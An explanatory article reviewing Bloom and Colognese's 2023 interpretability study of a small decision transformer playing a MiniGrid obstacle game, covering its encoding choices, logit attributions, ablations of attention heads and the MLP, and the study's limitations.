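# Decision Transformer Interpretability: Bloom and Colognese's 2023 study of a gridworld agent

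## The project, the game and the trained agent

*Decision Transformer Interpretability*, by Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese (February 2023), analyses a small neural network that plays a simple grid game and takes a target reward as input. The network heads for the goal when the target is high and runs into obstacles when it is negative. Bloom traced several of these behaviours to particular parts of the network. He also found that the way he had numbered the contents of the grid affected what the network learned and in places hindered its learning. He described the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence.

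The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what procedure a trained network runs by studying its weights and internal values. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much informal AI safety research is published, and began as Bloom's capstone project for ARENA, a training course in the engineering side of alignment research. Colognese suggested the topic and wrote the first project description, and he and Bloom had a few early meetings with Callum McDougall, who helped to run the course. Bloom did the rest of the work, building the code base, training the agents, making an interactive app for the analysis and writing the post in his own voice. He also thanks scholars of SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, for conversations, but mentions no closer tie to the programme. MATS's profile of Bloom places him in its 5.0 cohort, under Neel Nanda,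 and its page on the winter 2022–23 cohort does not list the project among that cohort's research.

### Imitating good and bad players with one model

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards or penalties, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that led to reward more frequent. Many of these algorithms also fit a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) replaced this approach with sequence prediction, the task language models are trained on.

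Training starts with recorded episodes, which can come from players of any quality. Each step of a record holds what the player saw and did. The trainer adds the reward-to-go (RTG), which is the reward the player collected from that step to the end of the episode and can be calculated only once the episode is over. If a player picks up two coins worth a point each, the RTG is 2 at the start, 1 after the first coin and 0 after the second. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then learns to predict each action from the RTG, the current view and, if its context is long enough, earlier steps. The network learns only which actions go with which outcomes, and nothing in the training marks a high RTG as good.

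During play there is no finished record from which to calculate the RTG, so the user chooses it. If the RTG is high, the network predicts the move of a player about to score well, and the agent makes that move. If it is low, the same network plays badly. A commenter on Bloom's post had trained a similar model on Frozen Lake, a toy navigation game, using recordings that mixed a competent agent's play with random moves. At an RTG of 1 the model reproduced the competent agent's actions, and at an RTG of 0 it chose evenly among all available actions.

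Bloom thought this worth studying for alignment because such a model is at once a simulator of agents, a small transformer and a reinforcement-learning agent. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, a follow-up post from October 2023, compares it to a language model, with the recorded episodes working much like a corpus of text and the RTG much like an instruction in a prompt. Bloom hoped to practise "retargeting the search", John Wentworth's proposal to find the part of an AI that represents its aim and rewrite it. He also hoped to explain goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong thing. Neither was possible in this first experiment. Bloom had picked the simplest problem he thought would be suitable, and expected to find something like search only in harder tasks such as mazes.

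The more immediate, practical attraction was that an experimenter can vary the RTG while keeping the agent's view exactly the same, so any change inside the network is a candidate cause of the change in behaviour. Bloom compared this to flashing lights on and off from a distance to draw attention to them.

### The game and the recordings

The game, Dynamic Obstacles, comes from MiniGrid, a Python package of small grid worlds. The agent is in a walled room of fixed size and can turn left, turn right or move forward at each step. A green goal square is always in the same corner. The obstacles are blue balls that move at random every step, whatever the agent does. Walking into a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, minus a discount that grows with the time taken.

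The agent sees only part of the room, a patch of 7 by 7 squares. It stands in the middle of the bottom row, facing up, so it sees six squares ahead, three to each side and nothing behind. Three numbers describe each square (the kind of object, its colour, and a state such as "locked" that matters only for doors and boxes), which makes 147 numbers in all. This numbering was a shortcut that had large effects on what the agent learned.

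All the reward in this game comes at the end of an episode, so the RTG stays constant throughout and in effect labels how the episode ended. An RTG of −1 means the player crashed, 0 means time ran out, and a positive value means the player reached the goal, with higher values for reaching it sooner.

To get recordings of play, Bloom trained a conventional agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error algorithm, and saved the episodes from its training. The agent learned to solve the game well, and the saved episodes had a wide range of rewards. Ideally, he would have written code to sample players of different skill levels, but saving the training episodes was much quicker. Episodes that reached 300 steps ended with a reward of 0, and a software quirk cut a few recordings short before that limit.

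This convenience affected the data. No episode has an RTG between −1 and 0, because no episode can end that way. Few have a low positive RTG, and far more are near 0.8 than near 0.3. The decision transformer also learned a tendency to go round the room clockwise. Bloom did not fully understand why, but suggested in the comments that the PPO agent had happened to succeed by going clockwise, training had reinforced the habit, and clockwise episodes had then dominated the log. A commenter proposed training several agents separately and sampling from each, so that the experimenter would know what was in the mixture. Bloom agreed that this would be better in the long run.

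### Inside the network

At each move, the network receives two vectors, or tokens. The RTG token is the target number multiplied by a learned vector. The observation token, which the post calls the state token, is the result of applying a learned linear map to the 147 numbers that describe the view. The network looks up another learned vector based on how many steps have passed and adds it to both tokens.

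A transformer keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The sum starts as the token itself. Attention heads copy information from one position to another and add it to the sum there. Then a layer of neurons, the MLP, processes each position separately and adds its output to the sum. Finally, a linear map uses the sum at the observation token's position to compute a score, or logit, for each of the three actions, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

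The network reads its action from the observation token's position, but the target enters at the RTG token's position, and only the attention heads can move information from there to the observation token's position. Any behaviour that changes with the target therefore depends on the heads, while behaviour that is the same at every target can come straight from the observation token.

Bloom trained models with 0, 1 or 2 layers, residual streams 32, 64 or 128 numbers wide, 2 or 4 heads, and a memory of 1, 3 or 9 timesteps. (A model with 0 layers has no heads, and so cannot respond to its target.) He tested them during training by having them play with a high target. The model that did well most reliably had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a memory of one timestep, so it sees only the current view. The short memory is less of a handicap because, according to the documentation of the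 *Decision Transformer Interpretability* code, the PPO agent also responded only to the latest timestep, so its moves at any given stage of its training did not depend on earlier views. The documentation's example command for training on the 8 by 8 version of this game specifies a network of the same shape, with 256 neurons in the MLP.

Bloom also simplified the design of Chen and colleagues to make it easier to analyse. He removed layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component, and the tanh functions that compress the values of the input tokens. Both make it harder to separate the contributions of individual components. With layer normalisation before the final map, the effect of one component on a logit would depend on the size of everything else added to the residual stream.

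### The forward/right direction

With those steps gone, it is possible to say exactly how much each component adds to a decision. Write F, R and L for the logits of "forward", "right" and "left". The softmax function gives

P(forward) = e^F / (e^F + e^R + e^L).

Adding the same constant to all three logits multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same factor, and the probability stays where it was. A single logit therefore means nothing by itself. A head that adds 2 to "forward" has no effect on play if it also adds 2 to "right" and "left". Only differences count, and the odds of one action against another depend on one difference alone:

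P(forward) / P(right) = e^(F − R).

Each logit is a dot product between the final residual stream, x, and a fixed vector belonging to that action: F = w_F · x and R = w_R · x, leaving aside any constant term. Hence F − R = (w_F − w_R) · x. The vector d = w_F − w_R is the forward/right direction, the main example of what Bloom calls a preference direction. And because x is a plain sum of what the components wrote, the difference splits into a sum as well:

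F − R = d · (observation token) + d · (head 0) + d · (head 1) + d · (MLP).

Here the observation token includes the vector for elapsed time. Each term is its component's attribution. A positive term pushes the agent toward moving forward, and a negative one toward turning right.

The split is exact, but the terms are not independent. The MLP's input includes the heads' output, so a change in a head's output changes the MLP's term too. These attributions show what each part contributed on a given move but not what the agent would have done without it, so Bloom disabled components one at a time to find out.

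Comparing two actions also leaves out the third. Suppose F − R is 2. If "left" scores far below the other two, the agent goes forward with a probability of about 0.88. If "left" scores as high as "forward", the probability drops to about 0.47, even though F − R is still 2. Bloom found that the logits for left and right rise and fall together to a large degree, so F − R can still be used to predict fairly well whether the agent will advance or turn, though not which way it will turn.

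He built an app that let him play the game himself and watch the attributions change from move to move. Much of the evidence comes from positions he reached this way.

### How well the agent followed its target

Before analysing the network, Bloom checked that it could simulate both better and worse players, rather than only playing well. He ran 500 episodes at each of a range of target RTGs and plotted the average reward against the target. A perfectly calibrated model would produce a straight diagonal line, but the actual curve is S-shaped.

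Bloom argued that the model was still good enough to study. With a target return of −1 the agent reliably fails, at 0 it mostly survives until time runs out, and near 1 it reliably reaches the goal. Targets between −1 and 0 never occur in the training data, so the curve there is little evidence of how well the network learned. The remaining weakness is between 0 and 1, where the agent should reach the goal late but before time runs out. Bloom explained that arriving after a precise number of steps is hard when randomly moving obstacles can delay the agent, and that the training data contained few examples of it.

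A commenter disputed the first half of that. Random obstacles might make it hard to arrive after exactly 14 steps, but an agent could still aim to arrive somewhere between 10 and 18, and the deviations would cancel out over many episodes. The objection seems right, because the curve plots averages, so randomness alone should widen the scatter around the line without bending it. The agent also has a way to time its arrival, since its input includes the number of steps elapsed.

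Bloom largely conceded the point for a model with unlimited data, but argued that with so few episodes at low positive RTG, the training signal there is weak. He added that training probably penalizes the network very little for arriving at the wrong time, compared with crashing when it should succeed or succeeding when it should crash, so it may use little of its capacity for timing. This fits another detail from the comments: given a target of 0.3, the agent tends to score closer to 0.8, where the successful recordings cluster. He did not test the explanation directly by retraining the model on a more even set of episodes.

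For the rest of the analysis, Bloom used the three targets where the agent behaves reliably. He used 0.90 instead of 1 because the time discount makes a full point unattainable. He tabulated the agent's behavior at each target as follows.

| Does the agent avoid… | RTG −1 | RTG 0 | RTG 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walls? | yes | yes | yes |
| obstacles? | no | yes | yes |
| the goal? | yes | yes | no |

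One reader asked whether the agent with a target of −1 might just be the agent with a target of 1 plus a constant bias towards turning left. Bloom answered that the two behave in characteristically different ways, and the table supports this. When the target drops from 0.90 to −1, the agent becomes more likely to step forward if a ball is in front of it and less likely if the goal is. A constant bias towards turning would make it less likely to step forward in both cases. The network must therefore combine the target with what it sees directly ahead.

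The row for walls is odd for a different reason. An agent with a target reward of −1 could get it by hitting the nearest wall, which, unlike a ball, doesn't move. But this agent appears always to avoid walls, whatever its target.

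## How the agent saw walls and the goal

The agent avoids walls at every target RTG because most of this behaviour comes from the observation token, which contains no information about the RTG. When Bloom watched the attributions during play, this token pushed strongly towards "forward" unless a wall was in the way, even when the goal was directly ahead. The agent therefore also steps onto the goal by default, and other components have to counteract this when the target is low. The token has much less effect on whether the agent walks into obstacles. Bloom traced this pattern to the numbers MiniGrid uses to describe a square.

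### Numbers for objects and colours

Each of the three numbers for a square belongs to its own channel. The Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, lists the values in *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*. In the object channel, an empty square is 1, a wall 2, a ball 6 and the goal 8. The colour channel runs from 0 for red to 5 for grey, so the green goal is 1, a blue ball 2 and a grey wall 5. An empty square also has a colour value of 0. In the state channel, 0 is an open door, 1 a closed one and 2 a locked one, according to Farama's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the official page for the game. The channel carries no information here because the game has no doors.

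Bloom passed these numbers directly to the network. This is a dense encoding, which represents each kind of object as a number on a single scale. The programmers who chose 6 for a ball and 8 for a goal only needed the numbers to differ, but the network multiplies each number by a learned vector, so their sizes matter. In the object channel, a ball has exactly three quarters of the effect of a goal in the same square. Bloom called this "really dumb". He had left out the usual alternative to keep the analysis simple, and didn't think about the consequences until it was well under way.

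That alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each kind of object its own yes/no input. MiniGrid includes a converter, listed in Farama's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, that uses 11 inputs for the kind of object, 6 for the colour and 3 for the state. A wall changes from (2, 5, 0) to a row of 20 digits, with a 1 each for "wall", "grey" and "open" and zeros elsewhere. The whole view grows from 147 numbers to 980. Since each input has its own learned vector, the network can learn to avoid balls without changing its response to the goal.

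### The square directly ahead

The dot product of an input's learned vector with the forward/right direction gives that input a weight, which is the amount that F − R (the "forward" logit minus the "right" logit) rises when the input goes up by one. For the square directly in front of the agent, Bloom found a weight of 0.27 in the object channel and −0.742 in the colour channel. He used them to work out what each kind of square adds to F − R:

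| Square ahead | Object | Colour | Contribution to F − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 − 0.742 × 0 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

Bloom concluded that the observation token strongly avoids walls, weakly seeks the goal and is roughly indifferent to obstacles.

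Comparing these totals with the one for an empty square, which his post does not do, makes their sizes easier to judge. Replacing the empty square with a wall lowers F − R by 3.44, which divides the odds of "forward" against "right" by about 31. Replacing it with the goal raises F − R by 1.15 and roughly triples the odds. A ball lowers it by only 0.13, which cuts the odds by about an eighth. These figures cover only the direct effect of one square, not what the heads and the MLP add.

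The colour channel accounts for all of the wall's negative effect, since the object channel alone would give a wall a slightly positive effect. Relying on colour works because grey has the highest colour number and every wall in the game is grey, but it would fail if the colours changed. By the same calculation, a red ball, which never appears in this game, would add 1.62, more than the goal does.

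The dense encoding limits how the network can respond to different kinds of square. Two weights determine its responses to all four kinds, so the responses to walls and the goal fix the response to obstacles. Bloom did not work out this relationship, but it can be calculated from his numbers: the obstacle's contribution is always about 0.26 times the wall's plus 0.68 times the goal's.

The network could still have treated a ball and the goal differently, even at this one square. If the object weight stays at 0.27 and the colour weight is c, a ball contributes 1.62 + 2c, which is negative only if c is below −0.81, not far from the trained value of −0.742. The goal contributes 2.16 + c, which stays positive until c falls below −2.16. Any colour weight between −2.16 and −0.81 would therefore push the agent away from balls and towards the goal. At −1.5, for example, a ball would add −1.38, the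 goal 0.66 and a wall −6.96, so the pull towards the goal would be weaker than in the trained network and the push away from walls even stronger. With one-hot encoding, the network could have set each response separately.

The example covers only part of what the observation token does. The view contains 98 numbers, not counting the state channel, and many of those for other squares also have weights on the forward/right direction. Bloom found the overall pattern noisy and gave two possible reasons. One is that the learned vectors also supply information to the heads and the MLP, so their direct effect on the action may be partly incidental. The other is that the weights may combine into a clear signal that is hard to recognise because it is spread over squares whose contents tend to occur together. He thought the network might be using larger features of the view, such as regions of wall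 and of empty space.

### Models that avoided the goal

Some of Bloom's early models learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. He blamed the dense encoding, which represents a ball as 6 and the goal as 8. If a network learns to avoid balls by putting a negative weight on the object channel, the goal's contribution is even more negative than a ball's. The network then has to learn a correction from another input.

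Bloom fixed the problem by over-sampling the last steps of episodes, so that they made up a larger share of the training examples. The setting for this is probably "prob_go_from_end", which is 0.1 in the example training command in the project's documentation. He called the over-sampling a hack and thought a model with one-hot encoding would not need it, though he also recommended it to speed up training on MiniGrid tasks in general. It probably works because a successful player steps onto the goal only once, in the last step of the episode. In a long recording, steps in which the player turns away from something or crosses empty floor easily outnumber this one, so getting it wrong adds little to the network's training loss. Drawing more examples from the end increases the effect of that mistake on the loss.

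After reading about the encoding, one commenter on the post had weakly expected the early models to avoid the goal. He took this as an example of the general view that reward shapes what a model learns but is not something the model pursues. Bloom agreed, and added that a simulator's built-in biases may make some kinds of player easier to imitate than others. Bloom thought the encoding had also made the agent follow positive targets less accurately, which would be another reason for the S-shaped calibration curve.

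One of the post's key claims is that the encoding strongly affects the network's algorithm. A later comment by Bloom weakens this claim. Oskar Hollinsworth asked whether the network could still detect which squares were close together after the grid was flattened into a list. Bloom replied that he believed so, and that he had since repeated the work with a better encoding and found mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

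His answer about neighbouring squares is doubtful. Each number in the list has its own learned vector, so nothing in the design marks two squares as neighbours, and the network would learn just as well if the list put the squares in any other fixed order. Bloom made much the same point himself about the one-hot input of his later model, MemoryDT, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (May 2023).

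The repeat is more important, but he gave no figures for it and did not describe the new encoding. If the encoding was one-hot, the exact arithmetic in the table cannot have carried over, because a wall would no longer have a colour of 5 that a single weight can multiply. Presumably something broader stayed "mostly similar", such as which components handle which objects.

We might expect that division of labour under any encoding, because the observation token is the same at every target. The agent should walk into a ball at −1 and avoid it at 0 and 0.90, so a strong response to this token in either direction would be wrong at some targets. A weak response that an attention head can adjust is a reasonable solution. Walls need no such adjustment, since the agent avoids them at all three targets. Bloom suggested that the encoding directly caused the agent to avoid walls much more strongly than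 obstacles, but this could also happen because only obstacle avoidance depends on the target. The encoding seems a better explanation for the particular weights and for the trouble with the early models.

Neither explanation accounts for the agent avoiding walls even at a target of −1. The recorded episodes may explain it. If the PPO agent learned to avoid walls early in its training, most of the recorded crashes would be with balls, and a model trained to imitate those episodes would have few examples of hitting a wall. Counting the two kinds of crash in the data would show whether this is plausible, but Bloom did not report such a count.

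### Too many cues

Even with a better encoding, it would be hard to tell which features of the room the network relies on. The goal is always green and in the same corner, and wall squares are always next to other wall squares, so a network can recognise the goal by its object number, its colour or the walls around it. Bloom wrote that this was partly why he was still unclear about some details of the model. He found the diversity hypothesis helpful for thinking about the problem.

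The hypothesis comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter and colleagues. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Each level has a random layout but draws on the same small set of images and rules. They found the third of the network's five convolutional layers much easier to interpret than the others. This layer located objects such as coins and enemies, and the positions of objects were what varied between levels. They proposed that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at that level.

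They supported the "only if" part by arguing that a network trained on uniform data can succeed by memorising, so it does not need to learn features general enough for a person to recognise. They did not mean the "if" part strictly, because variety alone cannot produce a feature that the task does not require, but they expected variety to be enough in most practical cases.

To test the idea, Hilton and colleagues trained two networks at each of seven settings, from 100 levels to 100,000, and two researchers rated how interpretable the networks' features were. Averaged over both networks and both researchers, the share of interpretable features rose from 20% with 100 levels to about 84% with 100,000. Success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The networks trained on 100 levels still completed almost all of those levels, apparently by using irrelevant background objects to track how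 far they had got. The ratings are weak evidence because they ranged from 4% to 53% at 100 levels, the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

They also described a problem with attribution that applies to Bloom's method. In CoinRun, coins and long walls appear at the end of every level. Suppose the network should raise its estimate of success by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. It could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same either way, but the attributions would suggest that the network treats walls as a good sign in the first case and a bad sign in the second.

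Bloom's agent can also spread its response to the goal across several squares of its view. Because the goal is in a corner, the agent can enter it from only two sides, and each approach always puts the surrounding walls in the same squares of the view. The goal square's contribution of 1.42 could therefore be larger or smaller, and if the weights on the nearby wall squares made up the difference, the sum would still be right for every position that occurs in this game. This makes the 1.42 an unreliable measure of how much the agent is drawn to a goal by itself.

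Balls, by contrast, move at random and can appear in many parts of the view. If the diversity hypothesis is right, the network's response to obstacles should therefore be easier to interpret than its response to the goal. Bloom did explain the mechanism for avoiding obstacles most fully. This fits the hypothesis but barely tests it, because he did not train a comparison model in rooms where the goal and the colours varied.

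*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a related effect of uneven training data. The experiment used 100 training distributions and measured the evenness of each by its entropy. A search for circuits that could explain a network found about 326 fewer for each additional bit of entropy. But each circuit had more possible interpretations with higher entropy, and a search that started from candidate algorithms found no significant effect of the data. Uneven data may leave a researcher with more rival explanations to choose between, which is a different problem from features that nobody can interpret.

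The recordings also lacked variety in the routes that players took, with a large share of episodes going clockwise. Bloom used this to explain both the agent's clockwise habit and a left/right preference in the observation token. In one position he described, with a target of 0.90 and a wall on the agent's left, the token strongly favoured "forward" over "right". A player going clockwise round the edge of a room always has the outer wall on the left, so the recordings would often pair that view with a step forward. In the token, the wall may therefore act as a cue to keep going. Both heads and the MLP also appeared to contribute to following the wall clockwise. Bloom did not test whether the habit would reverse if the model were retrained on anticlockwise recordings.

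## How the agent avoided obstacles and refused the goal

The agent's target determines whether it avoids balls and the goal, so the attention heads must be involved, even where the MLP also contributes. Bloom disabled the two heads and the MLP one at a time to find out what each did.

### Disabling one part at a time

He mainly used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average. The component still adds a typical amount to the residual stream but no longer responds to the situation. Bloom did this to head 0, head 1 and the MLP in turn, checked each of the agent's behaviours, and gave three positions as examples:

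| Position | Target | Part disabled | P(forward) before | P(forward) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the goal from above | −1 | Head 0 | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Facing a ball | 0.90 | Head 1 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| Facing the goal from the left | −1 | MLP | about 0 | 0.88 |

(His caption for the last example mentions an obstacle, but the heading and the text make clear that the agent is facing the goal.)

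Bloom concluded that head 0 keeps the agent from entering the goal from above when the target is −1 or 0, and that head 1 keeps it away from balls when the target is 0 or higher. Both heads only hold the agent back; head 0 does not draw it into the goal at a high target, and head 1 does not push it into balls at −1. When the agent does move into the goal or a ball, it is mostly because the observation token generally pushes it forward.

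These results come from single positions, and Bloom gives no rates over many positions or whole episodes. He could have repeated his calibration runs with a head disabled and counted the crashes.

The result for head 0 is the least clear. With the head disabled, the agent turns right with probability 0.24 and left with probability 0.28, so it is still slightly more likely to turn than to enter the goal. Other parts of the network were probably still making it less likely to enter.

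The MLP's role is harder to interpret. If the MLP keeps the agent from entering the goal from the left when the target is −1 but not when it is 0.90, at least one head must supply information that distinguishes the two targets. Bloom found that head 0 does not keep the agent from the goal on this side. Head 1 could supply the information, or either head might supply enough on its own. Disabling both heads at once would help to show which is true, but Bloom does not report trying it.

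The network has separate mechanisms for the two approaches to one square, which is plausible because it has separate weights for the two sides of the agent's view. An agent arriving from above has the outer wall on its left, while one arriving from the left has it on its right. Players going clockwise arrive from above, so the recordings probably contain more examples of that approach. This might explain why a head came to specialise in it.

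### How far to trust the ablations

Bloom got similar results with zero ablation, which removes a component's output altogether, so the results are less likely to depend on the average he used. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists several objections to mean ablation, including that it can put a network into states it would never normally reach, and zero ablation can do that too. The project's documentation mentions a stricter test, causal scrubbing, as future work. This test replaces internal values with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and checks whether the behaviour survives.

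Ablation can also mislead because later components respond to it. In language models, they often seem to compensate for the missing part, an effect called self-repair, which makes the part look less important than it was. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components are doing nothing new. They varied the strength of an important signal in four language models and measured 81 later components, mostly chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Removing the signal also removes the opposition to it, which looks like repair.

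Bloom's network has less room for self-repair because its two heads work in parallel, so neither can respond to the loss of the other, and only the MLP comes after them. In his examples, the MLP reinforced the heads. When he disabled head 0 or head 1, the MLP's push against "forward" also weakened. The jump from about 0 to 0.90 in front of a ball therefore includes both head 1's own effect and the MLP's amplification of it.

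Bloom had not yet worked out how the amplification happens. McDougall suggested comparing the directions the MLP's neurons read with the directions the heads write, since a close match would show which neurons pick up a head's output. Bloom planned to do this.

### What head 1 does with a ball

Bloom explained obstacle avoidance in more detail than any other behaviour, using a method from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The method splits an attention head's work into two parts. The QK circuit determines how the head divides its attention among the tokens, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends to a given token.

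When head 1 writes to the observation token's position, it can attend to two tokens, the RTG token and the observation token itself. Call these r and o, let a be the share of attention that goes to r, and let W be the matrix of the head's OV circuit. The head's contribution to F − R (the "forward" logit minus the "right" logit) is then

a × d · (W r) + (1 − a) × d · (W o),

where d is the forward/right direction. The share a depends on the scores that the QK circuit gives the two tokens, s_r and s_o:

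a = 1 / (1 + e^(s_o − s_r)).

For the square directly ahead, Bloom found that the object number has a weight of −0.244 in the score for the RTG token and the colour number a weight of −0.217. Their weights in the OV circuit's effect on the "forward" logit are −0.864 and 0.168. He did not multiply these out for each kind of square, but the calculation is the same as for the observation token:

| Square ahead | Effect on the RTG token's score | Effect on the "forward" logit if the head attends only to the observation token |
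|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

When the target is high, a ball lowers the RTG token's score, which shifts attention towards the observation token. The OV circuit then uses the ball's high object number to reduce the "forward" logit by about 4 more than it would for an empty square. The MLP strengthens this reduction enough to outweigh the observation token's usual push towards "forward".

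The right-hand column also shows that a wall has almost the same effect as an empty square, so head 1 adds very little to wall avoidance through this square. The observation token's direct effect has the opposite pattern, changing a lot for walls and hardly at all for balls.

Bloom thought the shift in attention also discourages the agent from moving forward by removing a push from the RTG token. The dot product of the RTG token's learned vector with the forward/right direction is about 1.13, so at a target of 0.90 the token has a component of about 1.02 along that direction. If the head copied this component unchanged, moving all its attention away from the RTG token would lower F − R by about 1.02 and cut the odds of "forward" against "right" by nearly two thirds. The vector has little effect on the choice between right and left, where its dot product is about −0.16.

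### Testing the explanation

Bloom inferred this forward push from the learned vector and did not show that head 1 passes it on. The 1.13 is d · u, where u is the learned vector, but the head contributes d · (W u), and the matrix W can shrink or reverse the push. Bloom partly acknowledged this, writing that the vector would contribute to "forward" if a head moved the information. His assumption is reasonable, because Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model mostly copied what they attended to. But he had the weights and could have checked it by calculating d · (W u).

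The shift in attention is also only partly established, because it depends on the difference between the two scores and Bloom's weights cover only the RTG token's score. A ball could also lower the observation token's score, in which case attention would shift less than the table suggests, or not at all.

His explanation covers only positive targets. The same weights suggest what might happen at the other two targets, though he does not work this out. The RTG token is the target multiplied by a learned vector, plus the vector for elapsed time, so the middle column of the table scales with the target, and its signs reverse at −1. A ball then raises the RTG token's score and draws attention away from the observation token, which weakens the OV circuit's suppression of moving forward. This would explain why head 1 stops the agent at 0.90 but not at −1.

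The mechanism is harder to apply to a target of 0. The middle column becomes zero, leaving only whatever effect the time vector has, so the RTG token provides no forward push that could be removed. Avoiding a ball would then depend on how much attention the head gives the observation token anyway. Bloom is not quite consistent about low targets. His table of behaviours has the agent avoiding obstacles at 0, but his discussion of ablating head 1 says the agent refuses to walk into them when the target is above roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The mechanism he describes fits that threshold better than it fits the table.

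The agent's behaviour at the goal is harder to explain. The goal's object number is 8, so head 1 reduces the "forward" logit more for the goal than for a ball, yet at 0.90 the agent enters the goal. Bloom points to the observation token, which favours stepping onto the goal. But the square ahead contributes only 1.15 more to F − R when it holds the goal than when it is empty, while head 1 can lower the "forward" logit by up to 5.88 more. If we treat a change in that logit as a change in F − R, as Bloom roughly does, the observation token's contribution outweighs head 1's only if head 1 gives that token less than about a fifth of its attention. The QK circuit should make such low attention less likely, because the goal lowers the RTG token's score even more than a ball does.

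If a high target makes head 1 steer the agent away from balls more strongly, it will tend to make the head steer the agent away from the goal more strongly too. This is because the target can change only how much attention head 1 gives the observation token, not what the head writes about the goal when it attends to that token. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar limitation in language models: a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

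Something else must therefore account for the difference. It could plausibly be the walls around the goal, since weights on those squares, in the observation token or in either head, could cancel the response to the goal. The MLP could also treat the two cases differently. Bloom's figures for one square are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, so his explanation of why the agent stops for a ball is more complete than his explanation of why it doesn't stop for the goal.

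### Playing the game as a method

Bloom modelled his interactive app on the interface OpenAI built for *Understanding RL Vision*. The app displays attributions during play and can also scan a range of targets while holding the position fixed, which shows where a component's contribution starts to change.

Bloom thought that playing and analysing at the same time could lead to a thorough understanding of a decision transformer. A player can walk up to a ball, see which component the attributions suggest is starting to lower the score for "forward", and disable (ablate) it to check within seconds whether the agent now crashes. Bloom called ablation "wildly useful" for tracing behaviours to components. He thought activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another, might also help, though it was perhaps more than such a small model needed.

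The drawback is that the player chooses the positions, so someone looking for obstacle avoidance will naturally stand in front of balls and may never try the less obvious positions where head 1 does something different.

### How localised the behaviours are

The ablation results surprised one commenter, who already believed that reinforcement learning produces behaviours triggered by particular contexts but had not expected those behaviours to be so strongly localised. Bloom had not expected this either, and said it was easy to think of reasons afterwards. He suggested measuring the localisation with something like excluded loss.

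Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) introduced excluded loss in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They found that a small transformer had learned to add numbers modulo 113 using waves of five particular frequencies. To calculate excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies from the network's output and measured its error on the training data. This would hardly affect a network that had memorised the answers, but one that relied on the waves would get much worse. Excluded loss began to rise long before the network did well on unseen sums, which showed that the wave-based method was already forming.

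Bloom did not describe such a test for his agent. One option would be to remove head 1's contribution along the forward/right direction and measure how much the network's error rises on recorded steps. If obstacle avoidance is as localised as it looks, the error should rise sharply on steps with a ball ahead and very little on all others. The test would also show how much other behaviour depends on head 1, which the example positions do not.

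Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the same neat division in larger models. If it appeared again with a harder task, a bigger network and a longer memory, he would be more interested in explaining when and why it happens.

Later work on language models supports his caution. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Disabling the components for one task reduced accuracy on it only slightly more than disabling those for another task. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. Sets of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons that mattered changed from one example to the next.

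In the model they examined most closely, the tasks mostly shared MLPs, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles. Similarly, Bloom's MLP helps the agent avoid balls as well as the goal. His heads look more specialised, although both also seem to help the agent follow walls clockwise.

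## Stated limitations, proposed next steps and the second model

Bloom also raised his doubt about larger models in his list of the study's limitations. He had analysed a tiny network with one layer, three possible actions, a memory of one timestep and no layer normalisation. He wrote that success under these conditions is only weak evidence that researchers will be able to interpret more complicated decision transformers. In the comments, Alex Turner described a harder case, a maze-solving network studied by a team he was supervising. That network has 16 convolutional layers, takes in raw pixels and has no running sum to split into the contributions of heads.

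Bloom also admitted the analysis was not very rigorous. He relied on linear attribution and on positions he reached by playing, so he might not have noticed counterexamples. He hoped readers would use the app to find some.

Bloom's last concern was that he had tuned the training to make the network interpretable. He kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, to give weight decay more time to change the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so even when the loss is flat, it can favour one solution over another that predicts equally well. Bloom wanted it to favour general rules over memorised cases. He had some evidence that the model played well long before it was interpretable, and he suspected that many models perform well without ever forming neat abstractions. If so, a developer who stopped training once performance levelled off could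 get a network that plays just as well but is much harder to explain.

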